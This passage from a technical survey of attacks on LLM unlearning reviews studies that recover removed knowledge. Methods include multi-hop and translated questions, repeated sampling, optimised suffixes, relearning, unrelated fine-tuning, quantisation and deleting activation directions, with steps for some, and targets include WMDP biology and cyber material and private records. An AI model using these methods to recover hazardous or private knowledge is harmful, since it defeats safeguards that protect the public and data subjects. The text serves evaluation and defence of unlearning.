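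The Llama model unlearned with RMU, by contrast, was right about 30% of the time when it answered, with or without the best prompt change. That is not far above guessing, and since the table reports the best of about forty changes, small gains near the guessing rate may be luck. Prompting alone therefore gives little evidence that this model kept its biology knowledge, although fine-tuning on unrelated text restored nearly all of it.

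Doshi and Stickland suspect that unlearning gives a model a filter that reacts to cues in the question, such as technical vocabulary. The unlearning texts were in English, so a question in Hindi may lack those cues.

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) test attacks on private records, using emails from the Enron Corporation and the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. They first ask the model directly for a person's details, then add worked examples to the prompt and use the number needed to measure how much effort the attack takes. That number is worth recording, but the examples can also let a model infer details it hasn't memorised. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, so a model that sees a few colleagues' addresses might work out the next one. Sending the same prompt to the retrained reference would show how often this happens.

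### Aliases and multi-hop questions

The question "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step to answer, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two, because the model has to get from the character to the book and then from the book to Stephen King. An attacker needs only some public knowledge about the target to write such multi-hop questions, which leave out the book's title, the cue that unlearning is most likely to have covered.

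*Breaking Chains* (2024) asked multi-hop questions of models that had unlearned single facts. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated how these questions are written. Its program asks the original model about a person, splits the answer into separate facts, asks about the people and works mentioned in the answer, and chains the facts into questions. This takes between 228 and 1,942 model calls per person, but the questions can be reused to test any number of unlearning methods.

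Twelve unlearning methods were tested on Llama-3.1-8B, with the famous people in RWKU as targets. On average, the unlearned models still answered 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. Every method leaked more with each added step. The original model answered 98.6% of the one-step questions but only 84.1% of the three-step ones. Relative to the original model's accuracy, the unlearned models' accuracy therefore doubled, from 20% on one-step questions to 40% on three-step questions.

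Aliases mattered much less. Replacing the intermediate name in a two-step question with another name for the same thing added 2.4 percentage points.

Shah and colleagues offer an explanation based on which layers handle each step. In the original model, the answer to a one-step question emerged in the middle layers. With a two-step question, the book emerged in layers 1 to 11 and its author in layers 12 to 32. Unlearning on direct questions may therefore damage one route to the author and leave another intact. This is plausible, but they traced the routes in the original model, so their results do not show that the second route survived unlearning.

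Another explanation is inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can work out an erased fact from related facts that remain, even ones it holds with low confidence. A retrained reference might make the same inference. In that case the leak reflects how narrowly the developer drew the forget set more than it reflects the unlearning method.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearned models on questions with six logical structures: chains of facts, applying a general rule to a case, aliases, combining several conditions, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a consequence that does not hold. The task-vector method trains the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 63.5% of the original model's accuracy on chains but only 27.6% on backward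 reasoning.

These results show that longer questions do not always leak more. On the same model, three of the six unlearning methods suppressed chains better than direct questions. The methods differed even more on aliases. NPO scored 71.9% on direct questions and 59.9% on aliases, while RMU scored 22.0% and 81.6%. After unlearning with a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words, accuracy on rule-application questions rose by more than half. A benchmark that contains only one of these question structures will therefore favour the methods that suppress it.

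### Asking the same question many times

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. A model can pass a greedy test just because the forgotten answer has gone from the most probable to the second most probable.

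Suppose that the model gives the forgotten answer in 2% of samples. The greedy answer will usually be something else. But an attacker who draws 50 independent samples will see the forgotten answer at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the 50. That is easy for a phone number, which the attacker can call, but harder for a date of birth.

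The calculation also assumes that this question leaks 2% of the time. A 2% average over a whole test could instead mean that one question in fifty always leaks and the others never do, in which case repeated sampling would gain the attacker nothing. A tester therefore has to count leaks for each question separately.

The leak@k measure, from Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, does this. It is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

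$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right],$$

where $S_j$ measures how closely sample $j$ matches the forgotten answer, from 0 to 1. Drawing only $k$ samples and taking the highest score would give a noisy estimate, so they draw $n = 200$ per question. If the score is simply yes or no and $c$ of the samples leak, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

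the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the 200 include at least one leak. With 4 leaks in 200 and $k = 50$ it comes to 69%. The gap from 64% is sampling noise, and over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the true value.

The table shows some of their results for TOFU on Llama-3.2-1B, as percentages. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE-GradDiff is their own method, which samples from the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

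| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

At 128 samples, NPO leaks about 12 points more than the retrained reference, which is a real leak but much smaller than its rise from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests. The reference never saw these authors, yet it scores 62.2%, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes guess right. An example from MUSE shows how such guesses arise. A news article reported that a Polish bus route numbered 666 would become 669. When asked for the new number, the reference, which had never seen the article, also produced 669 within 64 samples.

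RULE-GradDiff has the opposite problem. Its 4.1% leakage is far below that of a model that never learned the material, so it suppresses even answers that such a model would guess correctly. This may suit a developer who wants certain answers never to appear, but it is a large deviation from the retrained reference.

The NPO row also suggests that leakage is uneven, with some questions leaking in almost every sample and others in hardly any. If every question leaked in 20.6% of samples, 16 samples would reveal about 97% of the answers, but the measured figure is 55.8%.

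Sampling settings can hide this leakage. Temperature controls how evenly sampling is spread across tokens, and top-p restricts it to the most probable tokens that together reach a total probability of $p$. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that on TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more samples at temperature 1.0 and $p = 0.2$, but grew clearly at temperature 0.2 and $p = 1.0$. With $p = 0.2$, the most probable token is often the only one left, so sampling is close to greedy decoding whatever the temperature. Once a sample contains the first token of a forgotten answer, the model tends to produce the rest with high confidence.

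Attackers can also combine sampling with multi-hop questions. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sampling from the Llama model recovered 49.2% of the direct answers that NPO had seemingly removed, and 59.1% of the multi-hop ones. Recovery was higher for multi-hop questions in 14 of the 18 combinations of three models and six methods. Another attack repeats the question's key words, on the theory that unlearning mostly reduces the model's attention to them. It recovered 30.9% of the direct answers and 34.0% of the multi-hop ones from the same NPO model. Lucky guesses count as recovery here too, so these figures need the same comparison with a reference.

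### Prompts optimised on a copy of the weights

An attacker can also use an algorithm to search for a wording that elicits the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues append a suffix to the question and improve the suffix token by token. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to find replacement tokens that might make the correct answer more probable, tries them, and keeps the best. The same method works with a prefix.

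Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so an attacker who uses them to optimise an adversarial string has to do so on a copy of some model. Only the finished string counts as a query to the unlearned model. Attackers can use rewording, translation, multi-hop questions and repeated sampling without a copy.

Yuan and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained with NPO to unlearn one famous person from RWKU. Their adversarial suffixes beat attack questions written by GPT-4. Suffixes prepared on the original model worked nearly as well as those prepared on the unlearned models, perhaps because unlearning changes a model so little that the same string still steers it towards the answer.

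Their headline figure of 55.2% of questions must include many that the unlearned models answered without any attack, because the largest gain they report over asking without a suffix is 15.25%. Only the gain measures the suffix's effect.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

The correct answer guides the search for a suffix, so an algorithm that optimises a separate prompt for each question may encode the answer in the prompt. In that case, the model only has to decode the answer, and the attack succeeds whether or not the model ever knew the fact.

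*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) shows that soft tokens can force answers out of a model that never learned them. Soft tokens are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, so the attacker must run the model from its weights. The researchers counted the soft tokens needed to force out the answers to TOFU's questions. For Llama-2-7B, the average was 2.95 after fine-tuning on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning by seven different methods, and 3.07 for the base model, which had not been trained on TOFU. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also forced out random strings, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

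Ordinary tokens hold far less information than soft ones, but a suffix of twenty can still easily encode an answer such as a two-word name. It helps to optimise a single universal prompt over many questions, since one short string can hardly contain all their answers, and to score that prompt only on held-out questions.

Yuan and colleagues optimised each suffix over several questions, and at two of their three levels of attacker knowledge, the attacker did not have the test questions. Only the results at those two levels are safe from answer-forcing, and the suffixes beat GPT-4's questions there too. However, new questions can share an answer with the old ones. If "Harry Potter" is the answer to half of the questions about J.K. Rowling, a suffix that pushes the model towards those words will pass the held-out test. A tester should therefore hold out answers as well as questions, and try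 the finished suffix on a model that never learned the material.

Plain questions can also give away their answers. A question that lists three candidates and rules out two tests logic more than memory.

### The proxy attack

The proxy attack by Li, Zhu and colleagues uses deletion requests for other entities to damage a model's knowledge of a target. It also relies on a copy, but it recovers no knowledge. It belongs with the query attacks because, in its black-box version, the attacker can only query the provider's model and submit deletion requests.

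The attack exploits superposition, the tendency of a neural network to store more concepts than it has separate directions for, so that unrelated concepts share some of them. To find entities that overlap with the target, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Put each entity's name into the same set of questions and record the model's activations at the name, layer by layer.
2. Rescale the activations to remove the patterns that all entities have in common.
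3. Compute the cosine similarity between the target and each entity that the provider would agree to delete, and keep those that reach 0.9 in at least one layer.
4. Drop entities that overlap in only one or two layers, which may be chance, and those that overlap in very many, which would damage the model broadly.
5. Request the deletion of the most similar entities that remain.

Li, Zhu and colleagues drew the deletable entities from a pool of 100,000 in Wikidata and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 1. The worst damage was to Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of demographic groups, where the score fell from 0.850 to 0.281 after gradient ascent. Averaged over all settings with full access to the weights, scores fell by 0.331 on the targeted knowledge and by 0.082 on unrelated knowledge. Requests to delete the same number of random entities lowered the target score by only 0.052, so the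 choice of entities seems to matter more than the size of the request. However, they did not check that the model forgot the random entities as thoroughly as the chosen ones, so part of the gap may come from weaker unlearning of the random entities.

The black-box version of the attack chooses entities using one Qwen-2.5 model, the surrogate, and attacks the 7B model of the same family. A 3B surrogate lowered the target's score by 0.090 to 0.168, and a 14B surrogate lowered it by 0.148 to 0.288, close to the 0.145 to 0.358 achieved with the real weights. The attacker is limited by the number of requests and the size of the pool. On Llama, raising the number of deleted entities from 1 to 16 increased the damage from 0.117 to 0.417. These attacks assume that the provider lets strangers delete general knowledge on demand. A provider that checks who is asking, and why, would be much harder to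 attack.

### What to test and which budget to record

A benchmark for this scenario should include each kind of query attack, with a control that measures how much of the apparent recovery comes from guessing or from the prompt itself.

| Test | Needed to prepare it | Control | Budget to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and translation | a text box | share of questions answered; guessing rate | number of variants tried, including failures |
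| Worked examples | examples, preferably from another subject | same prompt on the retrained reference | examples per prompt |
| Aliases and multi-hop questions | public facts, or the original model's answers | same questions on the original model and the reference | questions per structure; model calls used to write them |
| Repeated sampling | a text box | leak@k of the reference at the same k | samples per question; temperature and top-p |
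| Universal prefix or suffix | weights of a named model | held-out questions and answers; a model that never learned the material | optimisation steps; training questions; length of the string |

WMDP has no retrained reference, so the closest substitute is probably a set of questions of similar difficulty about facts the model cannot have learned, such as invented facts.

Repeated sampling is the easiest test to add because it reuses the questions from all the other tests. Developers of new unlearning methods have begun to report it. For example, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name, includes leak@k among the tests for its unlearning method. In their benchmark PrivUB, Qian and colleagues found that input changes designed to extract knowledge, such as rewordings, could also strengthen membership inference.

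Attacks should be compared on similar query budgets. With 128 replies per question, a tester can sample one wording 128 times or try 32 wordings with four samples each. Comparing the best of 32 wordings with a single greedy answer could make rewording look effective only because it had more attempts. The simplest remedy is to plot recovery against the total number of replies for every attack and report optimisation steps separately, since those run on the attacker's own machine, where the provider cannot count or limit them.

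## Attacks that alter the unlearned model

An attacker who has a copy of the unlearned model can change it before querying it. The developer may have published the weights, or someone may have stolen and leaked them. Attackers can sometimes change a model without having a copy, because some companies let customers train a hosted model on texts they upload. A company can close such a service or screen the uploads, but a developer who publishes a model can't correct the unlearning in copies that people have already downloaded.

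A firm might restore the removed knowledge without intending an attack, for example by training a downloaded model to sort customer complaints.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | texts from the forget set or close to it; the weights or a fine-tuning service | weights, through training |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | any texts; the weights or a fine-tuning service | weights, through training |
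| Quantisation | the weights, no texts | every weight, through rounding |
| Pruning | the weights, no texts | some weights, which become zero |
| Removing or perturbing activations | the weights, usually with some example texts | activations, while the model runs |

### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, assumed an attacker who can train the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. Their attack has four steps:

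1. Collect a small set of texts related to the forget set.
2. Take out anything that answers a test question.
3. Train the unlearned model on the rest in the ordinary way, to predict the next word.
4. Ask the test questions again.

The attack uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the existing ones unchanged, so it needs little compute.

Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who had part of the forget set. In one experiment, a small model, Phi-1.5, had unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors by gradient ascent. For each author, they chose one book, trained the model on questions that never mentioned it, and checked whether the model could name it again. For example, after training on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, the model again named *Le Petit Sultan*, by the same author. They did the same with a Llama-2-7B model that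 had unlearned Harry Potter, training it on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger" and then asking about her. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier. On TOFU, the success rate fell when the attacker trained the model for more than about 40 steps.

In another experiment, the attacker had only public text. Hu and colleagues took 15 WMDP questions that the model could no longer answer, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, and relearning from the paragraphs raised it to 5.20. With NPO, the score fell to 1.00 and rose to 5.08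 after relearning. A model that had unlearned an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel also continued the excerpt much more closely after training on general descriptions of three main characters drawn from public facts.

Retraining an unlearned model on a text can restore an answer that the text does not contain. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", had it unlearn them, and then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original training data, the relearned model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one occurrence it never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely but seems to have left the link between them in place, which would explain why restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

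In the same experiment, the attack worked best when the attacker's text closely resembled the forget set. English passages ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair 100% of the time, compared with 20% for lists of women's names and 9% for gibberish. Japanese text also recovered it only 9% of the time, even though it ended in "Anthony".

This last result fits *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which reports that relearning depends mainly on shared sentence structure and only to a limited extent on shared topic. If many sentences in the forget set have the same structure, training on harmless sentences with that structure can undo the unlearning. The paper proposes varying the structure of the forget set's sentences before unlearning. For a tester, "related text" is therefore too vague a description of an attack, since a set of biology articles and a set of biology questions may differ greatly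 in how much unlearned knowledge they recover.

### Recovery or fresh teaching

A relearned model that answers a question about influenza correctly may have recovered the answer or just learned it from the attacker's texts. Hu and colleagues removed direct answers from those texts, but training on any well-written biology could still raise their WMDP scores just by making the model fluent again. The unlearned models often wrote poor text, and the grader judged the quality of each reply.

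Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the fact should end up with weights that are no different, apart from the chance variation in training. In symbols, if $Y$ is the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them is zero:

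$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of separate historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Divide the facts into five groups of 157, and train the unlearned model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

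The model cannot learn the fifth group from the other four, so if it answers questions about the fifth group well, the answers must still have been in the weights, and the training only undid whatever was hiding them. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, to make sure that the model had not merely unlearned one style of question.

They compare the result with the original model after the same training:

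$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the attack}}.$$

The original model is needed as a control because training on 628 multiple-choice questions can improve any model's score. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B, and tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining (years of events, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions), the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

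This recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 53% after the attack, which is a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Of the 35 points above the guessing rate, the attack has recovered 28, or 80%. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge was still in the model.

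The second control is a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and ran the attack's training on a model that had never seen this data. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some or all of that gap is probably luck, because they kept the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, and each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. A tester who reports the attack's best checkpoint should also report the control's best checkpoint.

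They also checked that the attack can recover knowledge that is certain to remain in the model. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

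When a model had learned the invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate after gradient difference or training on wrong answers fell below 35%. Accuracy must then have been below 35% as well, close to that of the model that never knew the birthdays. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust reports of robustness that rest only on TOFU or MUSE, where the model also learned the forget set through fine-tuning.

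The never-trained control is easy to run on invented facts, but unlearning may look too robust on them. The control is usually too expensive for the pretraining knowledge that matters most in practice, so the test there depends on choosing independent facts. Some forget sets don't allow this; Deeb and Roger point out that nobody could divide the ability to write code into separate facts. A low score also does not prove removal. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and exposing some facts would then not expose the rest.

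Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused this design in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. After unlearning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on four-fifths of a set of WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU had lowered accuracy on the remaining fifth from 57.6% to 28.7%, and the attack raised it to 54.6%. On biology, RMU lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 26.7% and the attack raised it only to 49.8%, so the 88% figure does not hold for every dataset.

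Xiao and colleagues also offer a reason why relearning works so fast. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation are the ones that many texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning on similar text pushes back along the same ones. With some simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction $k$ that the attack reverses is about

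$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $t$ the number of training steps and $c$ a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In their measurements, the high-variance directions often recovered by more than 90%. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found the same overlap in the weights: unlearning methods and a relearning attacker concentrated their changes in the same few directions. Both papers propose methods that unlearn in the quieter directions instead.

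### Training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning even when the training data are unrelated to the forget set. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of models unlearned with RMU by training them on ten unrelated examples. Such examples are very unlikely to teach a model virology, so the fine-tuning probably restored knowledge the models still held rather than teaching it anew.

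In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues show that relearning and unrelated fine-tuning can't be treated as one attack of varying strength. They attacked models unlearned on WMDP's biology material by training them for 100 steps on the forget set, or for 250 steps on one of three unrelated datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST-2 (judging whether a film review is favourable) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Relearning was usually the stronger attack, even though its steps were smaller and it used 400 examples, compared with 8,000 for each unrelated dataset.

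The unlearning methods ranked differently under the two attacks. Among methods without special protection, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood relearning better than RMU and representation rerouting, but this order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning. The table shows WMDP scores for Qwen2.5-14B, where higher scores mean the attack recovered more knowledge.

| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
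|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After relearning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After training on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| After training on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For NPO, training on MNLI recovered as much as training on the forget set. A benchmark that reported a single number for "weight attacks" could rank either method first, depending on which training data it used.

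This may be because NPO broke the model's ability to answer but left much of its knowledge in place, in which case practice on any clear task could repair that ability. Fan and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, NPO reduced the scores of all four answer letters to similar low values, whereas RMU mostly changed their order. The Qwen model unlearned with NPO also solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the one unlearned with RMU scored 0.90.

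Fan and colleagues' finding that RMU is nearly immune to unrelated training is harder to accept. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU with ten unrelated examples, and Doshi and Stickland undid it with unrelated web text. Fan and colleagues used different models and a single learning rate for every method, so RMU may have survived because they didn't tune the attack to it. Deeb and Roger instead tried six learning rates in each attack, and with an even wider search they recovered knowledge from a model that had been through RepNoise, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning.

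Part of the rise in their relearning scores may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge, because they trained on the forget set itself and had no control model that had never seen the material. This should matter less for comparing NPO with RMU, since both models were retrained on the same data.

Fan and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised jailbreak prompts. Methods that withstood relearning tended to withstand these prompts too, while resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated data predicted jailbreak resistance less well. They suggest this is because relearning and jailbreaks both use material about the forgotten subject to search for the worst case. They also suggest that some models may resist jailbreaks because unlearning has damaged their ability to write. In either case, a developer short of time would learn more about jailbreak resistance from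 a relearning test than from fine-tuning the model on unrelated data such as film reviews.

### Rounding and pruning the weights

Anyone with the weights can quantise a model by changing one setting in common software. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantisation alone can bring back much of the forgotten material. In one of its examples, the quantised model retained about 89% of the knowledge.

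The explanation starts with how rounding works. A simple 4-bit scheme, which Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, use for their simulations, takes one row of weights at a time, finds the largest absolute value in it and divides that by 7 to get the step size $s$. It then rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |w_j|}{7}.$$

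Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and the allowed values are −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.7. To protect utility, unlearning methods usually make small changes to the weights, so a weight can round to the same value before and after unlearning.

| Original weight | Unlearned weight | Change | Original, rounded | Unlearned, rounded |
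|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the weight started exactly on an allowed value and changed by less than half a step, so rounding restores the old value. If this happens to most weights, the quantised unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantised original, which still has the knowledge.

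The other rows show that half a step is not a sharp limit. A larger change can vanish if the weight does not cross a halfway point, while a smaller one can survive and even grow if the weight does cross one. When the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.04 vanishes in 60% of them and becomes a full step of 0.1 in the other 40%, so the average change is still 0.04. The arithmetic shows how quantisation can restore knowledge, but does not guarantee that it will.

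With 8 bits, the same scheme divides the largest weight by 127 instead of 7, so the steps are about 18 times smaller. A change of 0.04 then spans about seven steps, so rounding cannot erase it. Quantization should therefore recover much less of the unlearned knowledge at 8 bits than at 4.

Khan and Sohel used a LoRA adapter to unlearn TOFU data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then simulated rounding the adapter's weights. Rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forget set from 0.028 to 0.262 in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.008 to 0.151 in the one unlearned with gradient difference. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed.

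At 8 bits, accuracy was 0.000 for every method, including NPO, which had never forgotten the material in the paper's setup and scored 0.636 before rounding. The paper concludes that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but harmless rounding would have left NPO's score roughly unchanged. The simulation probably damaged the model, perhaps because it used a single step size for all the weights, so that one unusually large weight could make the steps too coarse for the rest.

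Khan and Sohel also tried a more realistic procedure, merging the adapter into the model and quantising the result with a standard library. This reversed the pattern. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.014 at 4 bits and rose to 0.110 at 8 bits. The library's 4-bit format spaces its values unevenly, which may account for part of the difference. They therefore limit their claim about 4-bit recovery to models that keep the adapter separate. Fan and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the benchmark. A tester should therefore quantise the model exactly as its users will, and report the software, format and number of bits.

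Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, so that a model takes less compute to run. Fan and colleagues list it among the attacks that can restore forgotten content, but did not test it. By the reasoning above, pruning small weights should be a weaker attack than rounding. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.02 to −0.01, pruning sets it to zero, which erases the new value without restoring the original. Pruning leaves a change from 0.30 to 0.26 in place. An attacker could do better by finding the weights or neurons that suppress the answers and removing only those, which would take example texts and some analysis. Because the two versions need different resources, a benchmark should list them separately.

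### Changing the activations

An attacker can also change the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Besides their fine-tuning attack, Łucki and colleagues deleted particular directions from the activations and recovered most of the capabilities that RMU had removed.

To delete a direction, the attacker first has to find it, for instance by comparing the model's average activations on hazardous and on harmless text. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is an activation vector, the attacker replaces $h$ with

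$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $d$ and keeps everything else. RMU is an obvious target, because it works by pushing activations on hazardous text towards one fixed direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose that the useful information is the 3 in $h = (3, 40)$ and the 40 is noise that RMU has added. Deleting the second direction leaves $(3, 0)$, and later layers can use the 3 again. Had RMU overwritten the 3 as well, the attack would have gained nothing. Its success therefore indicates that much of the information was still there under the noise.

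Other attackers use an algorithm to search for a small addition to the activations that makes the model give the forgotten answer. The addition may supply the answer itself, which is the same flaw as in the soft tokens that Chen and colleagues tested, so this attack needs the same controls. Deleting one direction for all questions has much less of this problem because it only removes information.

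Failing to find knowledge in a model's activations is weak evidence that unlearning removed it. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers trained to read answers from the activations of RMU models perform poorly, although jailbreaks can still extract answers from the same models.

### Which attack recovers the most

Qian and colleagues compared several of these attacks in their PrivUB benchmark. They took Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, and either quantised them or trained them on the retain set, general web text, or part of the forget set. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than quantisation, and training on part of the forget set usually recovered the most. They also combined relearning with prompt attacks, such as translation and adversarial suffixes. Each prompt attack recovered more from a relearned model than from one that had only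 been unlearned.

Results from 2026 mostly agree about fine-tuning and quantisation. Khan and Sohel simulated quantisation and also trained their models for 50 steps on 200 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The table gives accuracy on TOFU's forget set. SCRUB pushes the model away from the forget set while keeping its other predictions close to the original's, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

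| Method | After unlearning | After simulated 4-bit rounding | After training on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.436 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.222 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.113 |

Fine-tuning was a more effective attack than quantisation against two of the three methods, even though the training data was unrelated to the invented authors. SCRUB was the exception, so a developer still needs to run the quantisation test on a model that has passed a fine-tuning test.

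Sondej and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B after it had unlearned WMDP's biology facts. They scored the model by the average probability, in per cent, that it gave to each token of a correct answer. They stopped each unlearning method, including their own, RepSelect, once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount, so the methods did similar collateral damage.

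| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Relearning on other biology facts from WMDP | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on harmless biology texts | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on unrelated encyclopedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

Relearning gives the highest score in every column, as PrivUB would predict. But the NPO column is a poor test of any attack, because NPO lowered the score only from 16.0 to 13.7 within the limit on damage, leaving 2.3 points to recover. Relearning raised the score by 1.1, and the same training raised the original model's score by 0.8, although that model had nothing to recover. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore be an effect of the extra training rather than the return of forgotten knowledge.

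The model unlearned with RepSelect had forgotten much more, yet relearning raised its score by only 1.8 points, about 1 point more than the original model gained. Relearning was still the strongest attack, even though Sondej and colleagues had tuned all the methods to withstand it.

In the quantisation rows, the gap between the original model and NPO shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.7 at 4 bits, mostly because the original model's score drops. One would expect a smaller gap if rounding makes the two models more alike. Quantisation removed more knowledge from the original model than it restored to the unlearned one, which a tester can see only by quantising both models.

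## Attacks that exploit the deletion itself

The attacks described so far target knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Other attacks are possible only because a provider deletes something, and several of them work even if the provider retrains the model from scratch. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trace them to two causes. Each deletion leaves two versions of a model, and comparing them can reveal what the provider removed. Outsiders can also trigger deletions, so they can choose requests that harm the model.

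Even after the provider takes the old version offline, an attacker can compare the new version's answers with those saved from the old one. An attacker without the old weights, though, must have asked about the record before it was deleted.

### Detecting a deleted record

Membership inference can reveal a diagnosis if, for instance, a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease.

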